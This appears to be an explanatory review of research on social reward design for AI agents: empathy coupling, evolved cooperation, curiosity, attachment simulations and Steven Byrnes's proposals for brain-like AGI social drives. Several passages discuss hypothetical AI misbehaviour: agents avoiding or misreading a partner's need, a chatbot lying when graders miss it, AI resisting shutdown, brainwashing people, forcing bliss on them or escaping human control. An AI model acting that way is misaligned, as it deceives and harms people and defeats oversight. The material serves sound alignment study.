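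One such situation is when the helper is in severe need. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, one strong need reduces the value of satisfying another, as hunger inhibits sexual behaviour in animals. Suppose a designer treats the partner's shortfall as one more variable in the helper's own body, with n = 4 and m = 2. Ending a partner's shortfall of 2 is then worth √(2⁴) = 4 to a helper with no needs, but only √(3⁴ + 2⁴) − √(3⁴) ≈ 0.85 to a helper with a shortfall of 3. Under Yoshida and Man's simple sum, it would be worth the same to both helpers.

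### Looking away and misreading

A coupled agent acts to reduce its own drive, and helping may not be the easiest way to do that. Byrnes's Sympathy Reward raises the same problem because it also makes another's suffering unpleasant for the agent. Psychologists have asked whether people help to relieve their own distress. If they do, they should help less when they can leave instead.

In *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), Daniel Batson and colleagues had 44 women students watch another student, Elaine, apparently receiving electric shocks. They could offer to take her place. If they declined, some had to keep watching and others were free to go. The researchers raised or lowered empathy by telling participants that Elaine's values were like or unlike their own. The reading notes in adambrown.info's *doris and stitch moral psychology* give the proportions who offered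 to help:

| | Had to keep watching | Free to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 64% | 18% |
| High empathy | 82% | 91% |

People with little empathy mostly left if they could, but those with more empathy helped either way. The more empathetic people may have helped because they expected the memory of Elaine to trouble them if they left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* reports a 2009 experiment in which Stocks and colleagues found that empathy still went with helping when people thought they would easily put the victim out of their minds. According to the entry, a desire to help explains the results in situations like these better than a desire to end one's own distress, but the wider case for altruism is not conclusive.

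An artificial agent with a simple coupling term would probably act more like the people with little empathy. Suppose its partner has a shortfall of 0.6 and the coupling strength is 0.5, which adds 0.3 to the agent's drive. Helping would reduce the partner's shortfall by 0.4 and use 0.1 of the agent's own energy, for a net gain of 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1. If turning away reset the agent's estimate of the shortfall to zero, the agent would gain 0.3 without using any energy.

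The agents in Yoshida and Man's work and in Sanyal's could not avoid information about a partner's need, because it reached them wherever they went. Where an agent can avoid it, a designer could remove the incentive to do so by having the agent keep its last estimate of the partner's need until it saw evidence of recovery. The agent would still have a reason to avoid meeting anyone whose needs it did not yet know about.

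The agent could also gain by misreading its partner. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals judge food by taste before it has any effect on the body, which could explain their appetite for saccharin, a sweetener with no calories. A coupled agent might similarly come to prefer whatever makes its partner look satisfied. Yoshida and Man's agents had little opportunity to do this, because the decoder was trained only to recover the agent's own energy accurately and the partner could not fake its expressions. The decoder could still make mistakes, since a helper that has rarely been close to starvation has few examples of what starvation looks like.

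Experiments with rats suggest that distress can motivate helping, but that more distress does not always lead to more helping. In *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* (2016), Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues gave rats daily chances to free a cagemate from a tube that opened from the outside. Rats on an anti-anxiety drug freed their cagemates less often than untreated rats, though they readily opened the tube to get chocolate. But among the untreated rats, those with the largest stress-hormone response to a trapped cagemate later helped the least. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen write in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate* (2019) that researchers disagree about the rats' motive, since a rat may open the tube because it wants company.

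### Whether care requires a vulnerable body

Some advocates of homeostatic agents make the much larger claim that a machine must itself be vulnerable before it can care about others. Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that engineers use soft materials and sensors to build robots that can perceive threats to their own existence. According to Mind Matters' *How Far Have We Come With Giving Robots Feelings?* (2019), they hoped this would give robots a sense of well-being and empathy. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), a group that includes Man and Damasio, went further and called artificially vulnerable AI "necessary to prevent sociopathic robots". They argue that an AI that recognises or performs emotions without having any could understand suffering without minding it.

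*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) describes how care might develop in an agent with a body. Such an agent is part of a world that can damage it, and it can enter states, such as death, from which it cannot recover. To survive for long, it must keep its options open, or maximise its empowerment. Other agents can increase or reduce those options, so it has a reason to protect their ability to act. It may also come to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself, because its control over its own body is imperfect too.

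The step from usefulness to care is the weakest. An agent that protects others because they keep its options open has no reason to continue once they stop being useful. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that agents may restrict one another for short-term gain, but expect this to backfire in the long run. Whether it does depends on how much the agents need each other.

They cite Yoshida and Man's experiments as the most directly relevant evidence, but those experiments support coupling, not vulnerability. All the possessors had needs, and those without coupling let their partners starve. Coupling also doesn't require the helper to have needs. If the designer deleted D_possessor from the formula, the possessor would lose nothing by passing food. Yoshida and Man call an agent vulnerable if a worsening state makes it harder for the agent to look after itself. Only the agents in the open field,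 which could become too weak to move, clearly meet this definition, yet coupled agents helped in all three worlds.

Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite a simulation in which an agent that maximised the variety of its possible futures gave up some of its own freedom so that a pet could move around more. The agent received no explicit reward for helping, but it helped when its representation included the pet's states, an arrangement that resembles coupling.

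A body may be more useful for understanding others than for motivating help. Yoshida and Man's possessor learned to recognise hunger from its own hunger, so a possessor that had never been hungry would have had no examples to learn from. But a designer could instead train the decoder on labelled examples from other agents.

One objection to this programme is that a machine cannot have needs. Mind Matters (2020), an outlet sceptical of machine minds, argues that a robot would have to be alive, but not clever, to have homeostasis, and points out that termites manage it with very little individual thought. On this view, a variable called "energy" only simulates a need. The objection does not affect the experiments on helping, which concern only behaviour, and Sanyal explicitly makes no claim about empathy or consciousness. It applies more strongly to the claim that such machines would care,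 if caring involves feeling something.

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with a drive to survive might resist being shut down or corrected. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares people's priorities, but they offer no experiment comparing the two kinds of agent. The coupling experiments suggest that designers may not have to choose between them, because a helper can respond to a partner's needs without being rewarded for its own survival.

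## Whether a social motive needs a social reward at all

In the experiments on fairness and coupling, a designer decided that other agents should matter and wrote this into the reward function. Animals have no designer, so some researchers have asked whether selection alone would produce a social reward. Others have asked whether an agent with no social reward could become sociable because company is interesting or useful.

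### Choosing a reward by its results

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the reward an agent learns from and the standard by which an observer judges its life. They call this standard fitness, by analogy with reproductive success. The best reward function is the one whose learner achieves the highest fitness on average:

r* = the reward function r that maximises E[F(h)]

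Here h is everything that happens in the lifetime of an agent learning from r, F(h) is the fitness of that lifetime, and E is the average over all the environments the agent might face. Researchers call the search for r* the optimal reward problem. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, treated it as a way to design rewards for bounded agents (those with limited knowledge, time or computing power).

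The best reward function is always at least as good as the obvious choice, which is to reward fitness itself, because a reward for fitness is one of the candidates. It can be much better if the agent is limited.

In one of the 2009 experiments, an agent lived on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness counted only meals, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best reward based only on eating also penalised thirst. The most successful gave a hungry agent −0.05 per step if it was thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. With unlimited time, the agent could have learned the value of water from its meals. The thirst penalty saved time, but its size mattered because some other reward functions made drinking so attractive that the agent ate too little.

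A later experiment by Singh and colleagues shows a larger gap. An agent searched for worms at the ends of three corridors and could see a worm only when standing on it. Each time it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent planned as if its current view contained everything relevant, so it kept expecting food where it had found food before. When rewarded only for eating, it usually got stuck and averaged about 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random averaged 60.5.

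The best reward function that the researchers found raised the average to 408.7:

reward = 0.147 × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. The second term is about 0.49 for an action last taken 2 steps ago and 0.94 for one last taken 20 steps ago, so it kept the agent moving from corridor to corridor. Potential-based shaping could not have made this lasting change, because it leaves the best policy as it was, and here the best policy under the agent's faulty picture of the world was the problem.

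The rewards for eating and exploring are both in the formula because agents with them ate more worms, even though most people would call the first extrinsic and the second intrinsic. Singh and colleagues point out that even sex only predicts reproductive success, though more directly than childhood play does. They cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a complete understanding of the world would do best to want only descendants. Animals lack that understanding, so they can leave more descendants if they find useful steps rewarding in themselves.

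A social reward could arise in the same way as the penalty for thirst. If agents cannot work out how much they will eventually gain from good relations with their neighbours, selection may favour those that find such relations immediately rewarding.

### Whose fitness counts

When a reward benefits others, the result of the search depends on whose fitness the researchers measure. Sequeira and colleagues, for example, chose the weights on two foragers' social signals that gave the pair the highest combined score. When there was one food source, the pair scored 2,356 with those weights and −4,030 when rewarded for food alone. When there were two, so that both could eat at once, the social signals improved the score by only 2.5%.

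In a third version, one forager was stronger and always won when both tried to eat at the same time, so it had no need to share. The pair still scored 8,019 with the social signals and 442 without them, so the search favoured sharing. The researchers would have had little reason to expect this result if they had counted only the stronger forager's meals.

Natural selection often works on individuals, which makes generosity harder to explain. Suppose five agents play a simplified version of Cleanup. Each agent that cleans the river produces one extra apple for every member of the group, including itself, but gives up two it could have picked. If only one agent cleans, it loses 1 apple overall and the others each gain 1. If all five clean, each gains 5 − 2 = 3. But in any mixed group, a cleaner gets 2 fewer apples than an agent that does not clean, so if agents with higher scores leave more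 copies, a motive to clean will tend to die out.

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, studied this problem in the full games of Cleanup and Harvest. They let agents change on two timescales. Within its lifetime, each agent learned a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning. Over a much longer period, an evolutionary process copied and mutated the small neural network that supplied part of its reward:

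total reward = the agent's own apples, minus any fines + u(recent rewards of all five players)

The network u had only two hidden units. It took as input a running total of each player's rewards, in which each reward counted for 2.5% less with every step that passed. Mutation and selection set the network's weights, and the researchers did not specify whether other players' apples should be good or bad for the agent.

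Wang and colleagues trained a population of 50 agents and drew five at a time to play. They varied how they chose the players and how they selected the reward networks.

| Reward network | How agents were grouped | What decided which networks spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | At random | – | About 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| None | With similarly cooperative agents | – | The same |
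| One for each agent | At random | The agent's own score | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One for each agent | With similarly cooperative agents | The agent's own score | Very high in both games |
| One shared by all five players | At random | The group's total score | About as high as with similar partners |

The two successful designs performed about as well as the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues had written by hand.

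Grouping similar agents worked because cleaners then shared the benefits with other cleaners, as in the group where everyone gains 3. The researchers grouped agents by ranking them on how much they had cleaned in Cleanup, or on how far their earnings fell below the average in Harvest. This ranking gave an honest signal of cooperation, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agents cannot normally observe one. The shared network needs no such signal, but it prevents one kind of cheating by design, since no player can have a more selfish reward function than the rest of its group. Wang and colleagues compare the shared network to a cultural norm, which can spread because groups that hold it do well.

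The second row of the table is the most direct evidence on whether cooperation needs a social reward. In these games, agents that met similarly cooperative partners but were rewarded only for their own apples did no better than the baseline. Wang and colleagues think the evolved reward helped partly because, like guilt and envy, it reached the agent long before the effects on the group did.

The evolved networks differed between games, so selection did not produce one general-purpose kindness. In Cleanup, one of the two final weights ended up near zero, and Wang and colleagues conclude that agents only needed to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the two weights were large and had opposite signs, perhaps because an agent also had to respond when others took too many apples. In both games, every network received the other players' exact rewards, which is information that animals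 lack. Wang and colleagues suggest replacing these rewards with something like a smile or a frown, which agents could misread or fake.

### Company as the most interesting thing in the room

Some social behaviour can develop without any reward for it. McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023), in *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, modelled their experiment on a 2004 study of zebrafish. In that study, fish raised with companions of one colour type later preferred that type, whatever their own colour.

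McGraw and colleagues raised four orange and four blue artificial fish in separate virtual cups. Each fish saw through a simulated camera and learned from a single curiosity reward, which was the fish's error in predicting what it would see next, measured on visual features related to its own movements. Nothing in the program identified other fish or made them valuable.

After a million steps, the researchers stopped the learning and placed each fish between an orange shoal and a blue one. Over 1,000 trials each, the eight fish spent an average of 85.9% of their time near the familiar colour, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Five fish were above 90% and three were between 55% and 63%, though all eight had the same program and differed only in their random starting weights and experiences. When the researchers put all eight in one tank, each stayed closer to fish of its own colour.

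McGraw and colleagues explain how a reward for surprise could produce a preference for the familiar. The other fish were the least predictable things in a plain white cup, so a curious fish learned to approach them and kept the habit once learning stopped. If learning had continued, the fish would probably have moved on to whatever was less predictable. McGraw and colleagues accept that their account requires a limited period of learning, and compare it to imprinting, in which a young animal forms a lasting attachment soon after birth.

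They conclude that evolution would not have needed to discover a specialised mechanism for social grouping. The experiment shows that this is possible, but not that it is true of real fish. It also included no fish raised among moving toys. Such fish might have become just as attached to the toys, which would suggest that the fish preferred familiar moving things, whether or not they were companions.

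In *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023) put a curiosity-driven virtual infant in a room with two balls and a caregiver. The caregiver watched until the infant had pointed at something for five steps. If the infant pointed at the caregiver, they played hide and seek. If it pointed at the pink ball, the caregiver rolled the ball to it. If it pointed at the green ball, the caregiver threw the ball around the room and chased it. The infant received no reward for play or company.

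The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each kind of infant started a game, averaged over three training runs. Rounding affects some of the totals.

| What the infant's reward measured | Pointed at the caregiver | Pointed at a ball | Started any game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random actions) | 30 | 9 | 39 |
| Novelty | 15 | 76 | 91 |
| Uncertainty | 38 | 49 | 87 |
| Surprise | 7 | 66 | 73 |
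| Learning progress, first version | 23 | 18 | 42 |
| Learning progress, second version | 7 | 7 | 14 |

Curiosity can evidently lead an infant into play with a caregiver, but the result depends heavily on how the designer defines curiosity. Infants rewarded by the second measure of learning progress played less often than infants that moved at random. The infants that played most did so in large part because of the balls. Among them, those rewarded for novelty pointed at the caregiver half as often as the infants that moved at random. Those rewarded for surprise usually got the caregiver to roll them the ball, then spent most of their time knocking it back and forth between their own arms.

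The caregiver still helped the infant learn. In a second experiment, Doyle and colleagues varied how often the caregiver responded to pointing, from 1% of episodes to 99%. Infants with attentive caregivers learned to make better predictions about difficult scenes involving people and objects. So even an agent motivated only to learn may have good reason to seek out someone who responds to it.

### Attachment with and without a reward for closeness

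Infants go back to their caregivers when they are frightened, and psychologists disagree about whether this attachment comes from an innate drive or from what caregivers do for them. In *Does Infantile Attachment Require Intrinsic Reward?*, Zhou, Cross and colleagues (2024) compared two groups of simulated infants that moved along a line. One group had a built-in reward for staying close to the caregiver. The other group, which had only rewards from the caregiver and the surroundings, also developed infant-like attachment behaviour. The built-in reward made some overall behaviour more realistic but distorted the patterns within subgroups. The researchers call these results preliminary.

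An overlapping team's more detailed simulation shows how attachment can arise without a reward for closeness. In *Simulating variation in infant-caregiver attachment using reinforcement learning*, Zhou, Doyle and colleagues (2025) placed a caregiver at one end of a line of ten cells. The infant earned more for exploring farther away, but was also more likely to meet a hazard that made it distressed. Distress carried a penalty that grew over 30 steps. The infant's total reward was

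R = α·R_environment + (1 − α)·R_social

where R_environment covers exploration and distress, and R_social is 1 when the caregiver comforts a distressed infant, −1 when the caregiver punishes the infant and 0 otherwise. A comforted infant also became happy at once, so it could go back to exploring.

The researchers simulated 270 infants, varying the caregiver's behaviour and the infant's chance of calming down by itself at each step. Among infants that calmed down slowly, three patterns emerged that resemble those psychologists describe:

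- With a comforting caregiver, infants explored and came back when distressed, like securely attached children.
- With an inconsistent caregiver, who gave comfort on only 10% of steps, they came back and waited, like anxious children.
- With a punishing caregiver, they kept away when distressed and explored cautiously, like avoidant children.

Infants that calmed down quickly stayed far from the caregiver whatever the caregiver did. An infant with a 20% chance of recovering at each step recovers in about five steps, so it would often feel better before it reached the caregiver. An infant with a 2% chance stays distressed for 50 steps on average if nobody helps, so walking back five cells and waiting about ten steps for an inconsistent caregiver is much faster.

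Raising α from 0.2 to 0.8, which cut the weight on the caregiver's direct rewards from 0.8 to 0.2, had no clear effect on how far most infants stayed from the caregiver. Zhou, Doyle and colleagues suggest that rewards from the environment dominated the infants' decisions. Comfort has value even when its direct reward is small, because it ends distress and lets the infant explore again.

If a reward for closeness had distorted the subgroups here, the avoidant infants would have been the most likely to be affected, because the reward would draw them towards a caregiver who punishes them. This is only a guess about why the distortion occurred in the 2024 comparison. Neither simulation removed every social element from the infant's reward function. Infants without a reward for closeness still found the caregiver's treatment rewarding or unpleasant, a response that a designer had to build in.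 The simulations therefore test whether attachment needs a reward for being near someone, which is a narrower question than whether it needs any built-in social reward.

### Company, cooperation and care

An agent can seek company, cooperate for its own benefit, or care about another's welfare, and its behaviour may look the same in all three cases. The artificial fish sought company, but their reward included no measure of the other fish's welfare, so a starving shoal would have attracted them as much as a healthy one that looked and moved the same. A curious infant might even prefer a distressed caregiver to a calm one, since distress can be more surprising.

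The simulated infants returned to their caregivers because doing so increased their reward, and those that could calm themselves quickly did not return. An agent that cooperates for reward similarly stops when cooperation is no longer the more rewarding choice, even if its partner still needs help. The shaped learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma did this when they exploited a partner that always cooperated.

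An agent cares about another's welfare only if the other's condition affects what the agent tries to bring about. Sequeira and colleagues' foragers only partly meet this requirement, because their social signals rewarded them for holding back at the right moment and did not measure whether the other was hungry. The network that Wang and colleagues evolved for Cleanup comes closer because it made other players' apples rewarding in themselves, though an apple is only a rough measure of welfare.

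The benefit of cooperation explains why the evolved agents have their reward, since their reward networks spread by raising the group's score. It does not follow that the agents cooperate in order to get that benefit. The agent that evolved a penalty for thirst would go on drinking even in a world without food. In the same way, an agent that finds other players' apples rewarding has a reason to clean the river even when it will get none of the apples itself.

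## Rewards modelled on human sympathy and pride

The reward networks that evolved in Cleanup made other players' apples rewarding, but they received those players' exact rewards as input. People also seem to have evolved rewards that depend on how others are doing, but they have to infer what others feel. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has spent years trying to explain how the brain does this. He hopes programmers can copy the useful parts into a future AI's reward function.

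Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026) concern a kind of AI that does not exist yet. He calls it brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence) and expects it to learn by methods similar to the brain's, including reinforcement learning. The notes assume that a laboratory has already built such a system, that it pursues reward with no regard for anyone's welfare, and that its programmers have asked him what reward function to write instead. He looks to people for an answer because some of them are kind and honest, which suggests that some reward function can produce those traits. He would leave out some human drives, such as bloodlust and status-seeking.

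### Linking innate reactions to learned ideas

Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning system, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts with random connections and acquires everything a person knows. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of genetically specified circuits. It generates the reward for eating when hungry and the penalty for pain, so it corresponds to the reward function a programmer writes.

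Suppose Rita, an acquaintance, makes a remark about politics that implies her listener is stupid. The remark hurts, so on this view an innate circuit must have responded to it. But genes cannot have connected that circuit to the neurons that represent Rita, because those neurons began to represent her only after she and the listener met. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem. Learning alone does not solve it, because the learning algorithm needs a signal that marks its guesses as right or wrong.

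Goslings are a simple example of how an animal might solve the problem. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object, normally its mother, and follows it from then on. Byrnes suggests that an innate detector responds to anything roughly mother-like, and that a predictor in the learning system learns to recognise whatever the gosling is looking at when the detector fires. The predictor then stops learning, but its output still reaches the steering system, which rewards the gosling for staying close to the object. The detector would have to be crude, since goslings also imprint on boots and boxes. Imprinting is well documented, but this mechanism is a guess, and Byrnes says he has not read the literature deeply.

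*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) proposes a similar mechanism for people. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and ways of walking, and switch on a signal in the steering system that roughly means "thinking of a person". Predictors learn which thoughts accompany that signal, so the thought of an absent friend can switch it on too.

*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) uses spiders to explain why rewards need such predictors. Suppose the sight of a spider carries a penalty of 1. If only the sight triggers the penalty, closing one's eyes removes it, so a learner will learn to respond to spiders that way. If believing that a spider is nearby triggers a penalty of 0.6 even when it is out of sight, closing one's eyes removes only 0.4, so moving away is better. Byrnes calls this generalisation upstream of the reward, because the predictor changes the reward itself and not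 merely the learner's estimate of it. An estimate fades when no reward confirms it, as the child's estimate of the value of sharing did once the praise stopped.

The steering system also needs to register how the other person feels. Byrnes suggests that predictors first learn to recognise a person's own feelings from activity in the cortex. When that person notices someone else, say Zoe, the brain briefly disconnects its concepts of feeling from the signals from its own body. The concept that fits Zoe stays active, and the predictor passes it to the steering system. The predictor does not learn during this fraction of a second, so it does not treat its reading of Zoe's stress as an error about the observer's own. Yoshida and Man's agent likewise learned to recognise its own hunger before its partner's.

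Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It is faster than ordinary empathy, it is involuntary, and it need not lead to kindness. Its effect depends on whether the steering system has classed the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on how much arousal the encounter causes. Byrnes describes the circuit in words and diagrams, but a simplified formula would be

social reward = friend-or-enemy setting × arousal × the other person's apparent pleasure

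Suppose a boss and a neighbour both count as friends, with a setting of 1, and both seem equally pleased, also at 1. If meeting the boss causes arousal of 0.9 and meeting the neighbour causes 0.3, the boss's pleasure produces three times as much reward. If the boss becomes an enemy, with a setting of −1, the same pleasure produces a reward of −0.9. Byrnes leaves open what determines the setting, though he suggests that people who bring good things tend to become friends.

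### Sympathy and approval from one circuit

Byrnes divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds, depending on whether the circuit is set to "friend" or "enemy" and whether the other person is thinking about the one who gets the reward.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: it feels good when a friend is happy and bad when a friend suffers | Approval Reward: it feels good when a friend is pleased with me and bad when a friend is displeased |
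| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: it feels good when an enemy suffers | Provocation Reward: it feels good to annoy an enemy |

Byrnes argues that the desire for approval does not need a separate circuit, although it might seem to, because the brain would have to detect what Zoe feels about one person in particular. A person's innate detectors respond strongly when Zoe makes eye contact with him or says hello, and at those moments she is usually thinking about him. His brain therefore often registers her feelings when they are about him, and he learns to want her to like him. This would also explain why some people care more about being liked than about others' happiness. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but hardly notices a stranger across the room would get most of the circuit's rewards from approval.

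Byrnes would give an AI only the two rewards for friends, which a programmer could do by keeping the friend-or-enemy setting positive. However, *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* (2022), an earlier proposal to copy the basis of human kindness, warns that an AI able to love its neighbour might also have to be able to hate whoever killed that neighbour. Byrnes replies that an AI could oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victims, without spite. But he worries that an AI with no spite might fail to recognise it in others, and suggests that it may need a small amount, perhaps only during training.

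### How imagined approval becomes pride

If a thought can trigger reward, a person can enjoy approval that nobody has expressed. For example, when a boy shares his sweets while his mother is out of the room and imagines her watching, he gets a weaker version of the reward her smile would give him. In a passage reprinted in *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes guesses that a typical person may do this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. He identifies the resulting feeling as pride and thinks it shapes people's self-image, so that the boy comes to value being generous.

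Under Byrnes's proposal, merely considering an act can bring pride or shame. This is a possible mechanism for introjection, the stage of internalisation at which a child acts to feel proud or avoid guilt. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent also supplied its own approval when its caregiver was absent, but its internal model scored only states and actions. Cadenas (2023), in *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, independently argues that social reinforcement, such as approval, plays a part in cultural evolution. That supports the importance of approval but not any particular account of how the brain produces it.

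Byrnes objects to behaviour-only rewards because they penalise lying only when it is caught. In the earlier example, a chatbot earned 1 point for an honest answer and 2 for a lie that its grader missed. If its reward function also subtracted 3 points whenever the chatbot thought of itself as lying, an undetected lie would be worth −1, so an honest answer would earn more even on questions the grader could not check.

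Sympathy can also motivate behavior when nobody is watching. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers to destroy a distant planet of happy aliens and, in exchange, give Byrnes's spouse a small bubble tea. He would refuse even though nobody would ever find out, because his reward depends partly on whether he believes the aliens are happy.

Pride has a further advantage. An AI that wants people to admire it next year has a reason to manipulate them, but one that wants to act now in a way a fictional hero would approve of has nobody to manipulate. Byrnes calls the first desire consequentialist, because it concerns the future state of the world, and the second non-consequentialist. The difference can affect an AI's plans, because an AI that only wants people to end up in control could take power from them and return it later, while one that wants them to remain in control throughout could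 not. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward produces both kinds of desire, which makes it harder to predict what an AI with such a reward would do.

### The wrong moral circle and forced bliss

Byrnes's notes describe several ways an AI with Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward could go wrong. For some of them, he writes out an imagined argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

An AI's moral circle might include too few beings or too many. The AI could be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or it could spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Human experience gives grounds for pessimism. Sympathy may fail because people do not think about a sufferer, do not see them as a person, regard them as an enemy or as unimportant, or believe that the sufferer is fine. A friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, so people have a motive to let any of these things happen,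 and the easiest is to avoid thinking about it. Byrnes is more puzzled that people ever do pay attention. He suggests that pride in being compassionate, love, and the way anxiety holds a person's attention all help.

There are also grounds for optimism, because programmers would have more control than parents do. They could build reliable detectors for human faces and speech, and choose whose approval the AI wants. Byrnes leans towards making the AI care specifically about people, and letting animals benefit to the extent that people want them treated well. But an AI that keeps learning could change whom it cares about, just as people start or stop caring about bees after reading an essay or talking to friends. One reader of the notes adds that concern might fade gradually with distance, so an AI could recognize people far away as people and still give them very little weight.

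Sympathy Reward creates a different danger even when an AI cares about the right beings, because it favours their pleasure, which may not be what they want. A powerful AI with no other motive might put everyone on a heroin drip. Byrnes considers the temptation to slip antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink a milder form of this. He thinks Approval Reward usually prevents such behaviour in people because it leads them to respect others' preferences.

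The optimist argues that an extremely strong Sympathy Reward would lead to forced bliss and an extremely weak one would have no effect, so some strength in between should make an AI care without overriding everything else. The pessimist accepts this but points out that nobody knows the right strength.

The right strength of sympathy could also change as the AI becomes more powerful. Suppose respecting people's wishes is worth 1 to an AI, and forcing bliss on them is worth the extra pleasure multiplied by a weight for sympathy. If the AI can create 10 units of pleasure this way, it will respect people's wishes as long as the weight is below 0.1. If it later becomes able to create 1,000 units, the weight must be below 0.001, which may be too little to motivate ordinary help. Balogh's fixed penalties for neglect failed in a similar way once the reward for neglect became large enough.

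### Kindness without a balance of power

When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. A pessimist he imagines concludes that Byrnes's honesty depends on some chance of exposure. A much more capable AI could find lies that nobody would detect, so it might never picture getting caught. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it. The pessimist adds that people often behave badly when they have unchecked power over others.

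The optimist points out that Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the listener would not mind, but is hardly bothered by annoying people with an opinion he is sure is right. This suggests he is protecting his image of himself as honest and correct, not just avoiding disapproval. The optimist also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who in Byrnes's view stayed fairly humble through 30 years of great power. If human kindness does depend on occasional real disapproval, the optimist adds, designers might be able to adjust whatever causes this dependence.

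They could adjust how long the predictors keep learning. The chatbot, for example, loses 3 points whenever it thinks of itself as lying. If its predictor reduced that penalty by a tenth after each lie that brought no disapproval, the penalty would be about 0.94 after eleven such lies, and an undetected lie would then earn more reward than honesty. The penalty discourages those first eleven lies, so the danger would come from experiments, accidents and evasions too small to feel like lies.

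If the predictor stops learning, the penalty stays at 3, but it remains tied to the concept of lying that the chatbot had at that point. As the chatbot learns new concepts and new ways to mislead people, the old penalty may no longer fit. Byrnes calls this choice the visceral reaction updating dilemma, and leans towards letting the predictors keep learning, as people's do. He once associated stopping the learning with kindness, but now thinks that stopping it alone produces something more like a phobia.

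Byrnes concludes that pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only under certain conditions. His evidence is thin, consisting mainly of introspection and the example of one politician. A reader objects that someone who is confident of being right may expect others to agree eventually, so a desire for approval could still explain Byrnes's willingness to annoy people.

The 2022 proposal argued that superintelligence need not corrupt human values, since more intelligent people are no less kind than others. A commenter asked whether human kindness is stable only because people live among others with roughly equal power. The proposal's comparison does not resolve this question, because even very intelligent people depend on others. Another commenter suggested using simulations to find how much power an agent with human social instincts could have before its behaviour changed.

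### When goals crowd out principles

An AI with both rewards would have goals for the future as well as principles about how to act. Byrnes's pessimist imagines an AI that wants universal bliss but also to follow social norms. It could gradually change the norms, without breaking any, until they allowed forcing bliss on people, perhaps without having planned to.

The optimist replies that principles can take long-term effects into account. An AI that took pride in respecting people would notice that it was changing their values and would object. The pessimist finds this inconsistent, because the principles were supposed to help by not being about long-term results. The optimist answers that people can care about what kind of influence they have on the world, which includes both how they act now and what comes of it. Most people want others to be happy, for example, but would not force anyone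 into a pleasure machine. The pessimist thinks human culture may be heading that way in the long run.

Byrnes now rejects the claim that this problem is unsolvable in principle, though he still considers it a real danger in practice. Human beings show that goals and principles can coexist for a lifetime in agents of limited power, but programmers would still have to work out how to achieve the same balance in an AI and how to tell whether they had.

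### Pride in finding the truth

Byrnes describes two ways an AI might come to take pride in a virtue, using the example of a man who becomes a proud wine expert. In the person-first route, the man learns about wine because people he admires think highly of wine experts. In the desire-first route, he already loves wine, comes to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then feels proud of being like them.

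To teach an AI honesty by the person-first route, programmers could make it want the approval of an honest man called Hugh. Byrnes expects this AI to learn to make a good impression on Hugh, because Hugh would sometimes approve of things that had nothing to do with honesty, and his approval would be the common factor across all these occasions. Byrnes also thinks seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because Hugh's immediate reaction depends on how the AI comes across.

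Byrnes prefers the desire-first route. Along with the social rewards, he would give the AI an innate dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding, hoping it would come to take pride in honesty and clear explanation. He calls the result "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would study how to protect the world from dangerous AI and discuss the options with people, who would make the decisions.

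He accepts that a dislike of confusion does not make an AI safe by itself, since almost any agent with a goal benefits from understanding the world. His plan relies on an interaction between this dislike and Approval Reward that he cannot yet fully explain. He also acknowledges that the plan is convoluted and modelled partly on his own temperament.

This is Byrnes's favourite plan, but he writes, "I hate it and expect it to fail". People might ignore the AI's advice. An AI that cared too much about the future might escape human control and act on its own, while one that cared too little would give poor advice. He thinks the alternatives are worse. An assistant that wanted immediate approval would flatter people, and one that wanted their eventual approval might brainwash them. An AI designed to solve the problem alone would need an almost perfect idea of what is good.

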